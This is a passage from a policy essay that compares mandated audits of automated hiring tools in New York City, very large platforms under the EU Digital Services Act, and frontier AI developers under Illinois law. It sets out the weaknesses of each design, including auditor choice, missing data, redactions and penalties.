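For example, suppose a tool selects 50% of white applicants and 90 of 200 black applicants (45%), so the reported ratio is 0.9. Another 50 applicants didn't state their race. If all 50 were black, the selection rate for black applicants could be anywhere from 36% (90 of 250, if the tool selected none of the 50) to 56% (140 of 250, if it selected them all). The ratio could then be anywhere from 0.72 to 1.12.

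Where the audits disclosed enough to do this calculation, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. As the researchers say, the assumption behind that figure is extreme, because one group is unlikely to account for all the missing data. When they assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of races and sexes as the rest, the figure fell to 28%. Even then, a reported ratio of 0.85 or 0.9 shouldn't be very reassuring if a lot of data is missing.

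Some audits had little connection with real applicants. The city prefers "historical data" from actual use of the tool, but allows "test data" if there isn't enough historical data, and sets no requirements for how to produce the test data. About 16% of the reports used test data. In one case, the auditor generated applicants' scores with a random number function. Random scores give every group roughly the same result, so such an audit is unlikely to find bias even if the tool is very biased.

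Even real data may come from other companies. Auditors can pool the records of several employers that use the same tool, and an employer can rely on the result if it contributed some data or is using the tool for the first time. Gerchick and colleagues found apparently identical results in reports posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington, all for HireVue's tools. This may have been legal, but someone applying to one of these companies couldn't tell how the tool had treated that company's own applicants.

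The researchers had difficulty following changes from year to year. They found later reports for only 13 of 25 reports from 2023, although some employers may have stopped using the tool. Some of the new audits appeared to use data from the same period as the old ones. Some employers or auditors overwrote the old report by posting the new one at the same web address. Most reports also left out the date when the employer first used the tool, which the law requires them to include.

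Companies advertised the results despite these weaknesses. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features "are not influenced by any biases". One auditor announced that tools had "passed" even when it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants, and the researchers found no published audit in which that auditor had failed anyone.

### The state examines the city

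In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits government agencies, published a review that called the city's enforcement of Local Law 144 from July 2023 to June 2025 "ineffective". The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had relied mainly on complaints, so the reviewers tested the complaint process by calling the city's 311 hotline. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75% of the test calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that one caller was told to complain to the employer.

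The department had also checked 32 companies known to have posted audits, and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving the independence of auditors, the quality of the data and methods, and how employers had posted the results. The department hadn't used its own enforcement workbook or asked the city's technology office for help.

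The department checked only companies that had published something, so it couldn't have found an employer that used a biased tool and posted nothing, which is presumably a worse offence.

The department replied that it had no evidence of widespread non-compliance, and that it depended on complaints because its resources were limited. It accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to route complaints properly, check that audits are repeated every year, and sometimes ask employers to demonstrate their tools. But it declined to research why it received so few complaints, or to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about.

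The department's first defence is weak, though its limited resources are a constraint. An applicant rejected by software often doesn't know that the employer used any, and so doesn't know to complain. If the department waits for complaints and misdirects most of them, it will see little evidence of non-compliance whether or not employers comply.

This may be changing. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a more aggressive department under Sam Levine, a former federal consumer protection official who became commissioner early in 2026. The department has more money and staff, and a new research and analytics division. The law firm advises companies to make an inventory of their automated hiring tools. But most of the department's recent initiatives concern prices and subscriptions, so it is too early to say whether hiring audits will get much more attention.

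### What employers can fairly complain about

The employer is responsible for the audit, but the vendor usually has the data and controls the software. Applicants can decline to state their race or sex, and the city forbids auditors to infer them from names or other clues. The employer then has to publish an incomplete calculation that an opponent could use in court. Wright and colleagues note that no federal body has offered protection to employers whose audits reveal a disparity. No law requires employers to publish how often their human recruiters reject women or black applicants, so a company that replaced a biased recruiter with slightly less biased software would look worse than one that kept the recruiter.

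These are good arguments for moving some duties to vendors and for protecting employers that promptly fix problems they find, but weaker arguments for letting each employer decide privately whether the law covers it.

The city left the requirements for test data open so that good practice could develop in a new field. That was sensible in 2023, but good practice is more likely to develop if somebody reviews the resulting audits and rejects the bad ones.

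The table sets the law against the five steps of an audit.

| Step | The law fixes | The employer or auditor decides | The law omits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis | Compare outcomes by sex and by race or ethnicity | Whether the tool is covered | A pass mark; age and disability; whether the tool picks good workers |
| Inputs | Real applications, if there are enough | The period, any pooling with other employers, and how to produce test data | A limit on missing data |
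| Test | An independent auditor, every year | What access the auditor has to the tool | Experiments such as matched pairs |
| Analysis | Selection or scoring rates, and impact ratios | Whether the sample is large enough, and whether to leave out groups under 2% of the data | Margins of error |
| Report | A public summary | Its format and exact place on the website | A central register; a duty to keep old reports |

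Cen and Alur make a similar point about access, evidence and interpretation, which the rules mostly leave to the auditor. That freedom would do less harm if the law specified a question for the auditor to answer. Instead, the law specifies a calculation, and no result counts as a failure.

Adding a pass mark would not be enough to fix the law, because employers could still declare themselves outside it or quietly withhold a report, and a strict pass mark would give them another reason to do so. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers submit every audit to the enforcing agency, which would publish them all in one place and keep the old versions. Requiring every large employer to declare whether it uses automated tools in hiring, covered by the law or not, would also make a missing audit much easier to notice.

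### Europe's audits of very large platforms

The European Union's Digital Services Act covers far more than New York's law but applies to far fewer companies. It requires yearly independent audits of only the largest online platforms and search engines. Each company must first assess the "systemic risks" of its own service. Terzis, Veale and Gaumann (2024), in *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits*, list four kinds: the spread of illegal content, and harm to fundamental rights, to democratic processes, and to other interests such as public health. The assessment must cover the service's algorithms, including those that recommend and moderate content.

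The platform then chooses and pays an outside auditor, who checks whether the platform has met its duties under the Act. The auditor can demand relevant data, enter the premises and question staff. The fee can't depend on the result, and the auditor can't have sold the platform other services on the same matters in the previous year. The auditor's opinion is "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". If it is either of the last two, the platform has a month to explain how it will carry out the auditor's recommendations or why it won't. It must later publish the audit report and its response, though it can remove confidential information.

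The duty to respond clearly improves on New York's law. A platform can still refuse to change, but it has to give reasons that a regulator or journalist can quote back to it.

The Act tells platforms to identify and assess systemic risks "diligently", which is a much vaguer standard than an impact ratio. Suppose a video platform recommends material about extreme dieting to teenagers. One auditor might read the platform's risk assessment, see that it mentions eating disorders, check that a committee approved it, and give a positive opinion. Another might create accounts that behave like 14-year-olds' and count what the platform shows them. Both could say they had examined the same duty, but only the second would know much about what teenagers see.

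Terzis and colleagues expected this kind of problem before the first reports appeared. They pointed out that the Act doesn't prescribe methods for assessing algorithms. They also worried that traditional auditing firms would reduce ambitious ideas to standard procedures, and that subcontracting and tight deadlines would weaken the audits.

Platforms published the first round of reports in late 2024. Srba found wide variation among published audits, which supports part of the warning and makes it risky to compare platforms by their auditors' opinions. A negative opinion from a demanding auditor may reflect better on a platform than a positive one from an auditor who only read the policies. The audits still put far more information in public than the New York summaries do, and researchers could study them because the Act specifies which reports must exist.

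Auditing a few dozen companies is also much more practical than auditing everyone. Britain's Online Safety Act requires platforms to assess their own risks, and the government estimated that about 25,000 firms would have duties under it. Independent auditors with the right skills couldn't examine them all every year.

### Illinois and the frontier developers

Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act passed the state Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026).

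The audit duty applies to a developer that has trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, including its affiliates' revenue. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the operation count includes later training such as fine-tuning, and that California and New York use practically the same thresholds in their safety laws, though neither law requires an audit.

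The law is concerned with "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must have done one of three things:

- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be a serious crime if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
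- escaped the control of its developer or user.

From January 1, 2028, each large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. In the framework, the developer must explain how it decides that a model is dangerous, what it does to reduce the danger, how it protects unreleased models from theft, and who at the company is responsible. From the same date, the developer must also hire an auditor to examine every year whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the law. A company that crosses the thresholds later has 90 days to comply.

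The auditor must have access to everything reasonably necessary for the job, including unredacted versions of whatever the developer has published under the law. The developer can insist that the auditor read sensitive material on its premises and leave without notes or copies. These restrictions could make it hard for the auditor to prove a finding that the developer later disputes. Requiring the developer to preserve everything the auditor read would help.

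The audit report must describe any material departures from the law, with the reasons for them and recommendations. It must also assess the developer's internal controls, explain the method, and disclose the auditors' conflicts of interest. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report. It must also send a redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and to the attorney general. The developer must keep the full version while the model is in use and for five years afterwards.

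So the officials who enforce the law don't automatically see the full report. The attorney general could presumably demand it in an investigation, but would need a reason to open one, and the information that would provide that reason might be redacted. A better rule would give the state the full report in confidence. The legislature has already exempted some information related to the law from public records requests, so it had a way to protect the secrets in the report.

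### Auditing a promise the developer wrote

Under the Illinois law, an auditor can check strictly whether a developer kept its promises without judging whether those promises were good enough. Suppose a developer's framework says that a model is dangerous if it outperforms 90% of expert biologists on a test of laboratory planning. The auditor can check that the developer ran the test, recorded the score honestly and added safeguards when the model exceeded that threshold. But the developer chose both the test and the threshold, and the law doesn't require the auditor to decide whether 50% would have been wiser.

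Legislators had a decent reason to do it this way, because there is no agreed measure of these risks and a number written into a statute in 2026 could make no sense by 2028. The framework must also explain how the developer takes account of national, international and industry standards, so the requirement could become stricter as those standards improve. Until they do, a developer can easily comply with a framework that promises little specific, so readers of the first audits should read the framework before the verdict.

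Levi and colleagues add that the auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards and best practices. Hardly any exist yet for frontier AI. Latham & Watkins expect few suitable auditors at first, because accounting firms may lack expertise in AI safety, and safety researchers may lack experience with formal audits or enough independence from the developers.

Only the attorney general can sue under the law, for up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. For a company with more than $500 million in annual revenue, the first penalty is less than 0.2% of that revenue, so the fine alone won't deter much. A public finding that a company had broken its own safety rules would probably worry it more, especially if customers or investors paid attention.

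### California, Virginia and Washington

California is starting by setting up a register of AI auditors under AB 1405, alongside the voluntary verifiers under SB 813. Virginia has ordered a study.

California's order of work has merit because Illinois will need competent and independent auditors in 2028, and a public register in another state could help developers find them and help everyone else see who they are. Developers don't have to use the verifiers, though. Buyers, insurers or courts might eventually treat a missing verification as a bad sign, but only if enough companies take part for its absence to be noticeable.

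Congress could still pre-empt state audit laws by passing a federal law that overrides them. If it did so without requiring audits of its own, the Illinois audits might end before the first report appeared. Levi and colleagues report that Illinois acted despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state laws that regulate AI developers. In June 2026 the president signed an executive order that set up a voluntary government review of new frontier models, but an executive order can't repeal a state's statute by itself.

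A developer can satisfy Illinois's law by following a federal law, regulation or guidance document instead, if the state agency has decided that the federal standards are substantially equivalent. Companies would then avoid two audits on the same subject. A voluntary review before release seems unlikely to qualify, because it wouldn't check whether a company follows its safety framework all year.

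### Three designs compared

New York City, the EU and Illinois all compel somebody to commission an audit, but they differ on almost everything else.

| | New York City | European Union | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks the auditor? | The employer or the vendor | The platform | The developer |
| Against what standard? | None; the auditor reports ratios | The platform's duties under the Act, including managing systemic risks | The duties in the law, including following the developer's own framework |
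| With what access? | Not specified | Relevant data, premises and staff | Everything reasonably necessary, under security rules the developer sets |
| What is published? | A summary of the figures | The report and the platform's response, with redactions | A summary and a redacted report |
| Who enforces? | A city department; up to $1,500 per violation per day | Mainly the European Commission; up to 6% of worldwide turnover | The attorney general; up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |

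All three laws let the audited organization choose its auditor, which is surprising given the results of the Gujarat experiment. A legislature could keep almost everything else in these laws but have the regulator assign auditors and pay them from a central fund, as the researchers did in Gujarat. The regulator might eventually be able to pick auditors from California's register.

The three laws also differ in how easily outsiders can tell who is covered. The European Commission publishes the names of the platforms it has designated, so outsiders can easily see when a report is missing. In Illinois, large developers must identify themselves to the state every year from January 2027, and there are so few that journalists could probably name them all already. In New York, the Cornell students couldn't tell whether any of the 373 employers without an audit report should have had one.
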